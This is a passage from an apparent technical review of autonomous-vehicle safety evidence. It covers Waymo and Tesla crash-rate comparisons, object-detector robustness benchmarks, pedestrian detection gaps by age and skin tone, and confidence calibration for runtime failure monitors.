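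Waymo's driverless cars had 64 of these crashes in about 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. The ratio is 0.32 (95% interval 0.25 to 0.40), and for injury crashes it is 0.19 (0.11 to 0.32). Waymo's cars ran into the back of another car much less often than human drivers did, with a ratio of 0.09 (0.02 to 0.37). The reduction in being hit from behind was smaller, with a ratio of 0.60 (0.35 to 1.03), and could be due to chance. For cyclists the ratio is 1.19 (0.38 to 3.69), but this is based on only three crashes.

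The judgements about reportability are subjective, but they would have to be badly wrong to reverse the overall result. Teoh and colleagues rejected 308 of Waymo's driverless crashes as too minor. Waymo would match the human crash rate only if about 139 of those were crashes that people normally report.

The choice of benchmark has a larger effect on the estimated reduction in crashes. Teoh and colleagues at IIHS put the rate for human drivers in San Francisco at 1.27 injury crashes per million miles, while Waymo puts it at 6.71. The IIHS figure covers the whole urban area and counts only crashes that police recorded. Waymo's gives extra weight to the busy districts its cars serve and adds unreported crashes. Both choices are defensible, and Waymo's cars have 76% fewer injury crashes than human drivers under the IIHS benchmark and 90% fewer under Waymo's own.

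About half of the Waymo cars in the 64 crashes were empty, so there were fewer people to injure. This can't explain the whole difference, because Waymo also has fewer crashes in which an airbag inflates, and its airbags inflate whether or not anyone is on board.

### Faults in the crash reports

Both studies rely on crash reports that operators write for NHTSA. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) combined the reports of all driverless operators and used a language model to classify the written accounts. These accounts often omit facts that the same report records in coded fields. For example, the model classed 7.5% of injury crashes and 17.9% of airbag crashes as not worth reporting to the police because the written account did not mention the injury or the airbag.

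The coded fields can also be misleading. Waymo enters "none" as the operator of a driverless car, while Cruise, a rival that stopped driverless service in 2023, entered "remote". A researcher who searches only for "none" in the 2021–2024 data gets 455 Waymo crashes and one from another company. Towing is a poor measure of severity. In 791 crashes only the company's car was towed, compared with 159 in which the other vehicle was. Jang attributes this to companies towing any car that can't resume driving, however light the damage.

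The biggest gap in the data is mileage, which NHTSA doesn't require companies to report. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) explains that a crash rate could be calculated only because Waymo volunteered its mileage. Jang works around this by comparing the mix of crashes. The share of driverless crashes that involve a single vehicle is 0.19 to 0.56 times the share for human drivers, depending on the definitions used. That result covers every operator, but a company could have a reassuring mix of crashes and still crash too often.

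### Tesla's published figures

Tesla reports much larger mileages for Full Self-Driving (Supervised), its driver-assistance system. In November 2025 it claimed one major collision per 5.1 million miles with the system on, according to TeslaMagz's *Tesla FSD safety data goes public with real-time live counter*. The figure was 2.3 million miles for Teslas driven manually with active safety features, and 699,000 for the average American driver. The system appears about seven times safer than the average driver but only about twice as safe as manually driven Teslas with those features.

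Chance has little to do with these figures. By February 2026, Tesla had counted 830 major collisions in about 4.4 billion miles, as Drive Tesla Canada's *Tesla Releases New FSD Safety Stats After Crossing 8.2 Billion Miles Driven* reports, and with that many collisions the margin of error is about 7%. The criticism concerns what Tesla counts and what it compares the count with. In a letter to NHTSA, published by the Office of Senator Markey (2026), two US senators make four main objections, drawing partly on a Reuters investigation:

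- Tesla compared its own airbag crashes with national figures for crashes in which a vehicle was towed, a broader category that includes many milder crashes.
- The national average includes much older cars with fewer safety features.
- Tesla attributes a crash to the system only if it was on within 5 seconds of the impact, while NHTSA's limit is 30 seconds. A driver who takes over from a failing system may crash after Tesla's limit.
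- The count depends on data that the car transmits, and a severe crash can destroy the transmitter.

The letter also says that Tesla routinely redacts details of crashes in its reports to NHTSA. Koopman concludes in *New Tesla FSD safety data* that the company's own fine print undermines all of its headline claims.

Comparing Teslas with Teslas removes the problem of older cars. On this basis, Tesla's *Article 39*, a page supporting requests for regulatory exemptions, reports 40% to 69% fewer major collisions across different types of road. For Australia and New Zealand, techAU's *Driving with FSD enabled is definitively safer* reports 40% fewer collisions of all kinds over 160 million kilometres. These figures are more believable than a factor of seven, but drivers decide when to switch the system on, and they may avoid using it in conditions where it performs badly. A supervised crash rate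 is also weak evidence about the detector, because if the software misses a pedestrian and the driver brakes, the miss never appears in the crash count.

Crash rates are hard to compare over time when the mix of roads changes. In *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*, the pseudonymous critic Motorhead (2026) points to a sharp rise in airbag crashes, but also notes that non-highway driving rose from 36% to 42% of the system's miles in about a year. City streets are harder to drive on, so this shift could raise the overall crash rate even if the software got no worse.

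### Changing software and chosen roads

A track record is evidence about the system that produced it, but driving software keeps changing. Waymo pools every release in its totals because dividing the miles by release would leave too few for firm conclusions. It points out that studies of automatic emergency braking also pool different versions, and even different manufacturers. Pooling is reasonable for estimating the technology's overall effect, but it provides weaker evidence about the release now on the road.

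Suppose an update doubled Waymo's rate of injury crashes. A standard statistical test would need about 15 million miles of driving to have a good chance of detecting this. Over that distance, Waymo would have about 20 injury crashes instead of 10. Waymo drives millions of miles a week, so it could detect the change within weeks, but only after about ten extra crashes had injured people. For serious injuries, which are much rarer, the same test would need about 900 million miles.

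Companies also choose where their fleets drive. Waymo's comparison covers cities with hardly any snow and excludes freeways, and Quartz (2026) notes that Waymo's cars use only roads the company has mapped in advance. The benchmark accounts for location but not for time of day. The results can still be correct, but they apply only to Waymo and to similar conditions. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) compared Waymo's and Cruise's crash rates in San Francisco with those of human Uber drivers and found that Waymo's was lower and Cruise's significantly higher.

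There have been too few deaths to compare Waymo's fatality rate reliably with that of human drivers. At the American average, 271.3 million miles would produce about three deaths, and Waymo does not publish a separate fatality rate because it considers its mileage insufficient. The human average is also a lenient standard, since it includes drunk and distracted drivers, and it changes over time. Kalra and Paddock note that the American death rate fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013.

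Crash rates also leave a gap for someone choosing a detector. They depend on the tracker, the planner, remote staff and other road users as well as the detector, so they can't show how much the detector contributed, or whether the same detector would be safe in a different car.

### Ways to learn sooner

One answer to these problems is to release cars in stages. A company starts with supervised driving, then runs a few driverless cars in an easy area, and expands only if the results are good. Kalra and Paddock recommend pilot projects of this kind, along with rules that regulators revise as evidence comes in. RAND's *Estimating the Cost of Waiting for Nearly Perfect Automated Vehicles* models 500 scenarios in which releasing cars sooner could save hundreds of thousands of lives over time, provided that use on the road makes the cars improve faster.

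Evidence from before release also reduces the number of miles needed. A safety researcher's mailing-list post, *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, argues for asking how much driving adds to the confidence engineers already have. Suppose engineers see a 90% chance that a car's death rate is a tenth of the human rate and a 10% chance that it is ten times the human rate. If the fleet then drives 27.5 million miles without a death, Bayes' rule cuts the probability of the higher rate from 10% to about 0.6%. If that probability had started at 50%, it would still be about 5%. The result depends on how good the earlier evidence was, so this approach still needs something like a safety case. Waymo uses a safety case to decide whether a release is safe enough, then checks that decision against crash statistics.

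Milder crashes provide faster feedback. Bishop (2016), in *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take*, replied to the RAND report that crashes matter more than deaths for this purpose, since seat belts and airbags will still protect people in driverless cars. In his view, about a million miles would be enough. Thomas (2016) answered in the same thread that this holds only if the cars face the same range of conditions as human drivers, and face them as often. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) found that 6.1 million miles were enough to detect moderate to large differences in the rate of low-severity events.

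Companies also track signs of danger other than crashes, such as emergency braking, but these can be misleading. In the Australian and New Zealand figures from techAU, automatic emergency braking fell by 66% and harsh braking by 90%, but collisions fell by only 40%. The problem is worse when judging a detector, because a car that doesn't detect a pedestrian won't brake for them, so fewer emergency stops could mean either smoother driving or more missed detections.

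Simulation can test dangerous situations without hurting anyone. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation and replaced the human drivers with its software. In the role of the driver who had started the crash, the software avoided every collision, and in the role of the other driver it avoided 82%. Engineers can replay such scenarios for each new release, which solves much of the problem of testing software that keeps changing. But a replay tests the detector only if it supplies realistic sensor data. If the simulator gives the planner a correct list of objects, it bypasses the detector, and the test covers only how the car responds to those objects.

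## Whether benchmark gains carry over to rare and altered inputs

Serious crashes are too rare to show quickly how a car handles dense fog, a child beside a parked van or a ladder lying in the lane. Developers therefore have to test detectors on such inputs before release, and they disagree about how well a good score on ordinary images predicts performance on these. Hospitals have the same problem when they change scanners.

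One view is that detectors become more robust as well as more accurate as models grow and learn from broader data. Michaelis, Mitzkus and colleagues (2019) found in *Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection* that the detectors with the best scores on clean images also did best on damaged ones, which partly supports this view. The other view is that developers must measure and fix failures on rare and altered inputs separately. Mao, Chen and colleagues (2023) found in *COCO-O* that most older detectors had improved on unusual images no more than their ordinary scores predicted, although the largest models had done much better.

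The evidence differs between altered images of familiar objects, where the newest models have made large gains, and objects that are themselves rare.

### Fifteen corruptions at five severities

Michaelis's team built its test by using software to corrupt existing images in 15 ways: three kinds of noise, four kinds of blur, four imitations of weather or light (snow, frost, fog and brightness), and four digital effects such as JPEG compression. Each corruption has five severity levels, which makes 75 corrupted versions of the test set, all with the original labelled boxes. Developers are not supposed to train on these corruptions, because the test is meant to measure how a detector responds to corruptions it has not seen.

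The main result is the mean performance under corruption,

mPC = (1/15) × Σ over corruptions of [(1/5) × Σ over severities of P],

where P is the benchmark's usual score. Dividing mPC by the score on clean images gives the relative performance under corruption, the share of the score that survives. The table gives the results for Faster R-CNN. Cityscapes is a set of street scenes.

| Test images | Clean score | Corrupted score (mPC) | Points lost | Share kept |
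|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pascal VOC (IoU 0.5) | 80.5 | 48.6 | 31.9 | 60% |
| COCO | 36.3 | 18.2 | 18.1 | 50% |
| Cityscapes | 36.4 | 12.2 | 24.2 | 33% |

The detector lost the largest share on the street scenes, which contain many small objects.

Average precision uses confidence values only to rank boxes, so a score on corrupted images can understate the damage to a deployed detector. If fog lowers the confidence values for pedestrians below the threshold the car uses, the car misses them even when the ranking is unchanged. A tester would also have to report misses at that threshold.

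Michaelis and colleagues also tested detectors on photographs taken in real weather and at night, from the driving dataset BDD100K. A detector trained only on clear-weather images scored 27.8 in clear weather, 27.6 in rain and 23.6 in snow. One trained only on daytime images scored 30.0 by day and 21.5 at night, a loss of 28%. Many images labelled "rainy" show only a wet road, so the rain score may overstate how well the detector handles falling rain.

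Realistic simulated fog had a larger effect in a test on Cityscapes. The score fell from 36.4 to 30.2 in the thinnest fog, 25.1 in the next level and 18.7 in the densest. Those levels correspond to visibility of about 600, 300 and 150 metres, using the standard formula (about 3 divided by the fog's attenuation coefficient). Some of the objects missed in fog may have been invisible to a person too, but the test has no human score for comparison.

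### Whether better detectors lose less

Whether benchmark gains carry over to rare and altered inputs depends on how one measures the loss in performance. Michaelis and colleagues tested several detectors on corrupted COCO images. *GramLoop* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2026) applied the same corruptions to the detector built on DINOv3, which has one of the highest COCO scores. The table combines the two studies. The backbone is the part of a detector that extracts features from the image.

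| Detector | Clean COCO | Corrupted COCO | Points lost | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN, ResNet-50 backbone | 36.3 | 18.2 | 18.1 | 50% |
| Faster R-CNN, ResNeXt-101 backbone | 41.3 | 23.4 | 17.9 | 57% |
| Cascade R-CNN, ResNet-50 backbone | 40.4 | 20.1 | 20.3 | 50% |
| Hybrid Task Cascade | 50.6 | 32.7 | 17.9 | 65% |
| DINOv3 with a transformer detector | 65.6 | 54.9 | 10.7 | 84% |

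Among the 2019 detectors, a stronger backbone raised scores on clean and corrupted images by about the same number of points. Corruption still lowered scores by about 18 points, but because the clean score was higher, the share of it kept on corrupted images rose from 50% to 65%. Cascade R-CNN, which instead improves the later stages of the detector, gained 4.1 points on clean images but only 1.9 on corrupted ones. Michaelis and colleagues suggest that later stages can't recover the information if corruption has already ruined the features.

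The DINOv3 detector doesn't follow this pattern. It scored 54.9, whereas a fixed loss of 18 points would have left it with about 47.6. This is good evidence that a very large model can lose less than its clean score predicts, but the comparison isn't controlled. The DINOv3 system differs from the older detectors in size, training data and method, and it works on images enlarged to at least 2,048 pixels on the shorter side. Its clean score of 65.6 is inferred from another published figure because the comparison doesn't state it directly, but it matches the single-pass score that DINOv3's developers reported.

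The system that achieves this robustness is also too slow for a car. It takes 2.73 seconds per image on a data-centre processor, and a car at 50 kilometres an hour travels 38 metres in that time.

Faster detectors, which are closer to what a car could run, have not yet shown the same improvement as very large models. Becker, Weiss and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Aware Object Detection via Degradation Manifolds*, tested medium-sized versions of YOLOv9, YOLOv10 and YOLOv11 and the large version of RT-DETR, a real-time transformer detector, on COCO images with mixed corruptions. Performance fell in much the same way for all four as severity rose, despite their differences in YOLO generation and network design.

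### Six natural shifts

Simulated image damage does not change an object's shape or pose, so Mao's team collected real images. Their dataset, COCO-O, has 6,782 images in six groups: bad weather, paintings, cartoons, tattoos, sketches and handmade objects such as toys and origami. The team found the images by entering pairs of terms such as "cartoon" and "dog" into search engines, and labelled them with COCO's 80 classes.

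The team also introduced a measure of whether a detector does better than its COCO score predicts. From 11 older detectors, it estimated that each point on COCO is worth about 0.45 points on COCO-O. A detector's effective robustness is its score minus that prediction:

effective robustness = COCO-O score − 0.45 × COCO score.

| Detector | COCO | COCO-O, all groups | COCO-O, weather only | Effective robustness |
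|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN, ResNet-50 backbone | 37.4 | 16.4 | 25.1 | −0.4 |
| Faster R-CNN, PVTv2-B2 backbone | 45.6 | 24.9 | 37.8 | +4.3 |
| DETR | 42.0 | 17.1 | 30.0 | −1.8 |
| Deformable DETR | 44.5 | 18.5 | 30.2 | −1.5 |
| DINOv3 with a transformer detector | 65.6 | 66.3 | – | +36.7 |

Faster R-CNN with the older backbone loses 21 points, or 56% of its score, between COCO and COCO-O. DETR beats it by 4.6 points on COCO but by only 0.7 on COCO-O, so most of the gain did not carry over. Mao and colleagues suspect that the object queries DETR learns are fitted too closely to the training images, but they did not establish the cause. Changing the backbone to PVTv2-B2, a small transformer, raised the score by 8.2 points on COCO and 8.5 on COCO-O.

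The weather group is the most relevant to cars. The same change of backbone reduced the loss in that group from 12.3 points to 7.8. The average over all six groups gives snow and fog no more weight than tattoos, so the separate scores are more useful to a developer of a driving system.

The DINOv3 score reported by Chen and colleagues is slightly higher on COCO-O than on COCO, but this may hide a loss because the two sets contain different images. COCO-O has about four labelled objects per image, roughly half as many as COCO, and less crowded images may be easier. Mao's team found that COCO-O's larger share of single-object images had a negligible effect, though they tested much weaker detectors. The prediction of 29.5 for DINOv3 also extends a line fitted to far lower scores. These problems are unlikely to explain the 37-point difference between the predicted and reported scores.

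A more serious concern is that the largest models may have seen similar images before, rather than being robust to unfamiliar ones. DINOv3 learned from 1.7 billion images, which could easily include cartoons and snowy streets. Mao and colleagues raised this concern about the large models they tested in 2023. The best detector trained only on standard data had an effective robustness of 7.9 and didn't reach the top ten. The distinction matters for conditions that are rare both online and on the road, though it may not matter to someone who just wants a detector that works in snow.

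### Corrupted lidar and camera data

Dong, Kang and colleagues extended corruption testing to 3D detectors in *Benchmarking Robustness of 3D Object Detection to Common Corruptions in Autonomous Driving* (2023). They designed 27 corruptions for lidar and camera data, including bad weather, sensor faults, motion effects and misalignment between sensors. The review *Robustness-Aware 3D Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2024) describes the three resulting test sets, KITTI-C, nuScenes-C and Waymo-C. Across 24 detectors, motion-related corruptions caused the worst losses in performance. Camera-only detectors were very vulnerable to corrupted images, while those that combined cameras and lidar were more robust.

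*RoboFusion* (2024) notes that Dong's team corrupted only the validation data. The sets therefore test how a detector handles damage it was not trained on. *MultiCorrupt* (2024) provides a similar tool for nuScenes, aimed at detectors that combine lidar and cameras.

Researchers still use the 2023 sets KITTI-C and nuScenes-C. *Towards robust multimodal 3D object detection via visual foundation models* (2026) reports results on both. Its KITTI-C score covers only cars at moderate difficulty, so a detector could improve on it without finding any more pedestrians in the rain. Its nuScenes-C score averages over ten classes.

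### What a severity level measures

Becker, Weiss and colleagues (2026), in *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation*, argue that these tests mix up the causes of image damage and that their severity levels aren't comparable. They measured how much each corruption changes COCO images, partly with LPIPS, a learned estimate of how different two images look. By that measure, JPEG compression at level 5 changes an image about as much as Gaussian noise at level 2 (0.416 and 0.419). Even within one corruption, a higher level doesn't always change the image more. Elastic distortion, which warps the image, scores 0.511 at level 2 and 0.207 at level 3.

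Two software libraries can also use the same name for different effects. "Gaussian blur" at severity 1 visibly softens the image in one library and leaves it unchanged in another, so readers can learn little from a published score for "blur, severity 1" unless the tester names the library.

Similar-looking image damage can have different causes. Defocus depends on the lens and an object's distance, while motion blur depends on relative speed and exposure time. Smoothing by the camera's software is often uniform across the image. A detector that works on images with simulated Gaussian blur may still miss a cyclist blurred by motion. Becker's team therefore labels each kind of damage by its cause and appearance. The team also includes 16 faults of real cameras, such as damaged sensors and transmission errors, some of which make detection fail abruptly instead of gradually.

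Elastic distortion also moves objects without moving their labelled boxes. A detector that correctly locates a moved object can therefore fail the IoU test, especially if the object is small. Part of the measured drop in performance then comes from the misplaced boxes. The problem affects one of the 15 corruptions in Michaelis's average.

Detectors also do worse on photographs taken at night and in snow, so the finding that they get worse on damaged images holds despite these criticisms. But the criticisms make small differences in mPC hard to interpret. Fog counts for one fifteenth of the average, the same as JPEG compression, so a detector that lost 15 points in fog would lose only 1 point of mPC.

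Measuring the damage to images more precisely would not solve this either. In Michaelis's results, corruptions that changed pixel values more tended to harm detection slightly less. Fog and brightness alter the whole image but leave local shapes intact, while impulse noise changes few pixels but has a drastic effect on detection. Becker and colleagues acknowledge that their measurements describe the damage to an image and do not predict how hard detection becomes. A driving benchmark would have to weight conditions by how often cars encounter them and how much harm a miss would cause, as the harm-weighted metrics do for objects.

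### Rare objects and unusual settings

All of these tests use familiar classes. *CODA* (2022) instead collects 1,500 real driving scenes with about four unusual objects each, such as a dog crossing the road, from more than 30 categories. Detectors trained on large driving datasets had a mean average recall of at most 12.8%. Average recall is the share of objects found, averaged over several IoU thresholds, so loosely placed boxes also lower it. A detector designed to flag unknown objects was not reliable either.

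The researchers chose the scenes for their unusual content, so the 12.8% doesn't estimate how often a car would overlook something on an ordinary trip. The detectors also date from 2022 or earlier. Newer text-prompted detectors might do better on unusual objects, but someone still has to think to name them in the prompt.

A detector trained on a class of object can still miss it in some places. Rosenfeld, Zemel and Tsotsos showed this in *The Elephant in the Room* (2018) by cutting an object out of one COCO image and pasting it into another. In their best-known example, they moved an elephant around a picture of a living room. Detectors found it in some positions, missed it in others and sometimes mislabelled it. Objects elsewhere in the room also changed label or went undetected, although nothing had covered them.

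Part of the explanation is that a detector's features for one location draw on a much larger area of the image. This usually helps, because a blurred upright shape on a pavement is probably a person, but it can cause errors when the surroundings are misleading, such as when a person is standing on a motorway. Some of the errors may also come from the unnatural edges and lighting of pasted objects. The paper shows that such failures exist in ordinary detectors, but it presents striking cases without estimating how common they are, so a developer couldn't derive a miss rate from it.

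Some unusual inputs are deliberate. Gupta and Passerone (2025) note in *An Investigation of Visual Foundation Models Robustness* that attackers can make vision systems misclassify objects by attaching printed patches or stickers.

### Children and people with darker skin

A detector's average score can also hide worse performance on some kinds of pedestrian than on others. For *Age and gender bias in pedestrian detection algorithms* (2019), Brandao added age and gender labels to an older set of pedestrian photographs. All 24 of the leading detectors he examined missed a larger share of children than of adults. The differences between men and women were not statistically significant.

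*Bias Behind the Wheel* (2024) repeated the comparison on a larger scale, with eight detectors and 8,311 images. The miss rate was about 20 percentage points higher for children than for adults.

Size could account for much of this gap. A 1.1-metre child standing 30 metres away looks as tall in the image as a 1.75-metre adult at 48 metres, and detectors miss more small objects. Researchers could test this by comparing detection rates for children and adults of equal height in pixels. If the gap disappeared, a higher-resolution camera might help more than extra photographs of children. Until detection improved, missing the child would be just as dangerous, because the car is still 30 metres away.

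The evidence on skin tone is weaker. In *Predictive Inequity in Object Detection*, Wilson, Hoffman and Morgenstern (2019) divided pedestrians in BDD100K into lighter and darker groups using the six-type Fitzpatrick skin scale. The detectors were less accurate for the darker group, by about 5 percentage points on average, according to press reports. Neither time of day nor partial occlusion of pedestrians explained the difference.

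The first version of *Bias Behind the Wheel*, released in 2023 under a title about the risk to dark-skinned people, reported a skin-tone gap of 7.52 points, which widened in dim, low-contrast scenes. The summary of the revised version discusses age first and no longer gives a figure for skin tone.

These studies leave room for dispute. Skin tone is hard to judge from a distance, which probably explains why *Bias Behind the Wheel* has only 3,513 skin-tone labels compared with 20,115 for age. Its skin-tone results therefore describe people who are relatively easy to see. Small groups also make the estimates imprecise. If a detector misses 30% of a group of 500 people, the 95% margin of error is about 4 percentage points either way, nearly as large as the difference Wilson's team reported.

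Critics also object that researchers tested public models, not the detectors that companies put in cars. The results are therefore limited evidence about any particular vehicle. This is also a reason for companies to publish their own results by group, since outsiders can't test those detectors. The evidence for a detection gap by age is already strong, because two studies with different images and detectors found one.

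### How much the remedies help

The easiest remedy is to change the training images. Michaelis and colleagues replaced each image's texture with that of a randomly chosen painting but kept the image's content, which leads the network to rely more on shape. Training on both the original and altered images improved the results as follows.

| Test of Faster R-CNN | Standard training | With stylised images added | Gain |
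|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes, 15 corruptions | 12.2 | 17.2 | +41% |
| Cityscapes, densest simulated fog | 18.7 | 26.2 | +40% |
| BDD100K, real snow | 23.6 | 24.2 | +3% |
| BDD100K, real night | 21.5 | 22.5 | +5% |
| BDD100K, real rain | 27.6 | 28.0 | +1% |

Training on stylised images lowered the clean score by only 0.1 points on Cityscapes and by 1.7 on COCO. Michaelis and colleagues see a link between robustness to simulated and to natural damage, because every result moved in the right direction. But scores improved by about 40% on simulated damage and by 5% or less on real photographs, which supports a more cautious reading. The weather in BDD100K was often mild, so there was less of a loss to recover there. At night, however, the detector's score fell by 8.5 points, and training on stylised images recovered only 1 of them.

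COCO-O lets readers compare several remedies applied to the same starting model, Faster R-CNN with a ResNet-50 backbone. ImageNet-21K and Objects365 are large labelled image collections.

| Change | Effect on COCO | Effect on COCO-O |
|---|---|---|
| Stylised training images | −0.7 | +4.0 |
| Backbone pretrained on ImageNet-21K | +1.5 | +2.3 |
| Whole detector pretrained on Objects365 | +4.7 | +2.9 |
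| PVTv2-B2 backbone | +8.2 | +8.5 |

Pretraining on Objects365 is the best of the first three on COCO, but stylised images help more on COCO-O. Stylised images lower ordinary mAP, so a developer who chose by that score would reject them. However, COCO-O may favour them because one of its six groups consists of paintings.

Some kinds of augmentation improve robustness more than others. When Mao and colleagues trained a small YOLOX detector without MixUp, which blends pairs of training images, its COCO-O score dropped from 19.8 to 17.7. Removing random colour changes lowered it by only 0.3 points. Longer training raised the COCO score without a matching improvement in robustness, which suggests that some late benchmark gains come from fitting COCO more closely.

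The pretraining method matters as well as the amount of data. SwAV, which learns from unlabelled images, raised Faster R-CNN's COCO score by 1.2 points but lowered its COCO-O score by 0.9. DINOv3 also learned from unlabelled images, but on a much larger scale, and its results are the best evidence for pretraining. Adding computation to DINOv3 helps little. *GramLoop* runs part of the network again for each image, which nearly doubles the processing time and raises the COCO-O score by only 0.25 points.

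Synthetic images can provide scenes that are hard to photograph. In *Driving in the Matrix* (2017), Johnson-Roberson, Barto and colleagues trained a detector only on scenes from a video game. The detector found vehicles in KITTI's real images better than the same network trained on real street scenes, though it had many times more training images. For altered inputs, Michaelis and colleagues cite work by Volk's team, who improved detection in real rain by adding simulated rain to the training images. Both results concern common objects. A simulator can also produce thousands of images of rarer objects, such as wheelchairs or fallen ladders, but the detector may learn how the simulator draws them rather than how they look in real images.

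The most direct way to address a known gap, such as SMIRK's anomaly check rejecting a construction worker, is to collect more images of that case. None of these studies did this and measured the improvement. The closest result is that YOLO-World detected rare classes better after training on added image-caption data, though that data was not aimed at any particular gap.

Collecting data for one weakness probably does little for others. Michaelis and colleagues cite a finding by Geirhos and others that training image classifiers on one kind of corruption did not improve their performance on other kinds. A developer who collects images of fog should therefore expect better detection in fog but test separately at night. Developers also need a way to find the inputs the fleet handles badly, because nobody can list every unusual object in advance.

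### A test that could settle the dispute

The two sides mostly rely on different evidence. Those who expect larger models to be more robust can cite DINOv3's results on altered images of common objects. The evidence against this view includes *CODA* and pedestrian detectors' failures to detect children, but much of it comes from smaller or older models. To settle the question, a study would need to test both these models and newer, larger ones on the same rare cases.

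Researchers would photograph new road scenes after the models' training data had been collected, so that no model could have seen them. The scenes would include night, fog, children, road workers and objects outside the usual classes. The researchers would match each rare case with an ordinary one at a similar distance and size in the image. They would test large models like DINOv3 and versions small enough to run in a car. Before the test, they would publish predictions based on the models' scores on clean images. They would then compare miss rates at each detector's operating point, set beforehand on other images.

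Researchers would need about 1,100 different people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between a 2% miss rate for ordinary pedestrians and a 4% miss rate for an unusual group, at the usual 5% significance level.

If newer models that can run in a car missed rare cases hardly more often than matched ordinary cases, without special training on the rare ones, developers could rely much more on general progress. If the gap persisted as scores on clean images rose, or closed only after targeted training, rare inputs would remain a separate problem. If only models too slow for a car closed the gap, the next step would be to test whether a smaller network can learn the same robustness from them.

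## Whether a detector can tell when it is failing

Even a good detector will sometimes fail on rare or altered inputs, so it matters a lot whether the system can recognise these failures. If it can, a car could slow down, stop or call on a human driver, and a clinic could have a doctor review the video again. Engineers call the component that raises the warning a runtime monitor.

A monitor would be useful under any of the four views of what makes a detector good enough. A benchmark score is better evidence if the car can recognise conditions that the benchmark didn't cover. Someone who weights errors by harm can accept a higher miss rate if warnings come before the dangerous misses. A safety case has to cover what happens on unfamiliar inputs. A fleet operator can study thousands of warnings long before there are enough crashes to count.

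It is hard for a detector to tell when it is failing, mainly because a missed object has no box in the output and therefore no confidence score that could be low. Suppose a detector correctly finds two parked cars, each with confidence 0.95, but outputs nothing for the pedestrian standing between them. Nothing in its output shows that it missed someone. If the network produced a pedestrian box that scored just below the confidence threshold, lowering the threshold would recover it, but sometimes there is no such box. The detector can also output the same empty list whether the road is clear or fog has hidden everything on it.

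### Calibrated confidence scores

A detector is well calibrated if about 80% of the boxes it gives a confidence of 0.8 are right. The usual measure is the detection expected calibration error (D-ECE), from *Multivariate Confidence Calibration for Object Detection* (2020). The tester sorts the boxes into bins by confidence and compares each bin's average confidence with its precision:

D-ECE = sum over bins of (boxes in bin / all boxes) × |average confidence − precision|.

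Suppose a detector's 100 boxes fall into two confidence bins. The first has 60 boxes with an average confidence of 0.9, and 48 of them are right. The second has 40 boxes with an average confidence of 0.5, and 16 of them are right. Precision is 0.8 in the first bin and 0.4 in the second, so confidence is 0.1 too high in both, and D-ECE is 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.10. The tester can also bin boxes by position and size, which would reveal a detector that is overconfident only about small objects.

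The D-ECE formula has no term for misses, so the detector in the example would still score 0.10 if it also overlooked 50 pedestrians. *A Review of Uncertainty Calibration in Pretrained Object Detectors* (2022) criticizes most evaluation methods for not explaining how to count missed objects. *Towards Safe, Real-Time Systems* (2022) calculates a different measure, the Brier score, over the labelled objects, so the score includes misses but leaves out false alarms.

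Oksuz, Joy and Dokania (2023), in *Towards Building Self-Aware Object Detectors via Reliable Uncertainty Quantification and Calibration*, criticize earlier evaluations for checking either the class or the position of boxes, but never both. They propose a version of D-ECE in which confidence has to match precision multiplied by the average IoU of the correct boxes.

Kuzucu, Oksuz and colleagues, in *On Calibration of Object Detectors* (2024), found that most studies measured D-ECE on boxes with a confidence above 0.30 but measured AP on up to 100 boxes per image, so the two scores described different sets of boxes. The choice of threshold also affected which method ranked best. Cal-DETR, a detector trained with a calibration term, did best at 0.30 but did worse than temperature scaling at every other threshold they tried. Temperature scaling is a simple correction that adjusts all the scores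 of a finished detector with one number.

Several papers had reported that special training gives better calibration than corrections of this kind. *Bridging Precision and Confidence* (2023) reported that its training loss beat strong calibration baselines. Kuzucu's team found that these comparisons often used corrections fitted on a different dataset from the one used for the test. The table shows how much this matters for Deformable DETR, a transformer-based detector, on COCO. Isotonic regression corrects raw scores by mapping each one to the quality observed for boxes with similar scores, without changing the order of the boxes.

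| Method | D-ECE (×100) | AP |
|---|---|---|
| no correction | 12.8 | 44.1 |
| Cal-DETR | 8.7 | 44.4 |
| isotonic regression fitted on Objects365 | 14.2 | 44.1 |
| isotonic regression fitted on COCO | 1.3 | 44.1 |

Calibration corrects a detector's scores very well when new data match the data used for calibration. When the data differ, the corrected scores are less reliable than the uncorrected ones. A developer who calibrates a detector on summer roads in one country therefore can't assume that its scores are reliable in other seasons or countries.

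Calibration is still useful in practice. *Evaluating Large-Vocabulary Object Detectors* (2021) notes that a single confidence threshold gives consistent results only if scores mean the same thing in every class. Calibrated scores also help a planner react sensibly to a low-confidence detection, for example by easing off the accelerator for a possible pedestrian scored at 0.3. But calibration can't help when the detector outputs no box.

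### Unfamiliar objects

Another approach is to recognise when an object belongs to a class the detector never learned. In an open-set test, researchers leave some classes out of training and check whether the detector marks objects from those classes as unknown.

Such tests are hard to score. Training images contain many objects that nobody labelled, and the network learns to treat these as background. If the training images included unlabelled deer, for example, the network learned to ignore deer. Oksuz and colleagues argue that researchers therefore can't clearly define an unfamiliar object at the level of individual boxes. They also note that earlier test sets had only 1,000 to 2,000 unfamiliar images.

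Their solution is to accept or reject whole images. For each image, the program takes the three most confident boxes and averages their uncertainties, where uncertainty is 1 minus confidence. It rejects the image if the average exceeds a limit. To set the limit without unfamiliar images, they used ordinary images with the labelled objects blacked out.

Several detectors were tested on 110,000 images without familiar objects and 45,000 images with them. The measure was AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen unfamiliar image gets a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen familiar one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The detectors for everyday objects scored 0.94 to 0.95 overall. They scored over 0.99 on photographs of house numbers, but only 0.84 to 0.86 on everyday scenes with unfamiliar objects, which are harder and more realistic.

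The result depends heavily on how the program combines the boxes' uncertainties. When it added them up across all boxes instead of averaging those of the best three, Faster R-CNN's AUROC fell to 0.21, far worse than guessing. The researchers attribute this to the many low-confidence boxes in each image.

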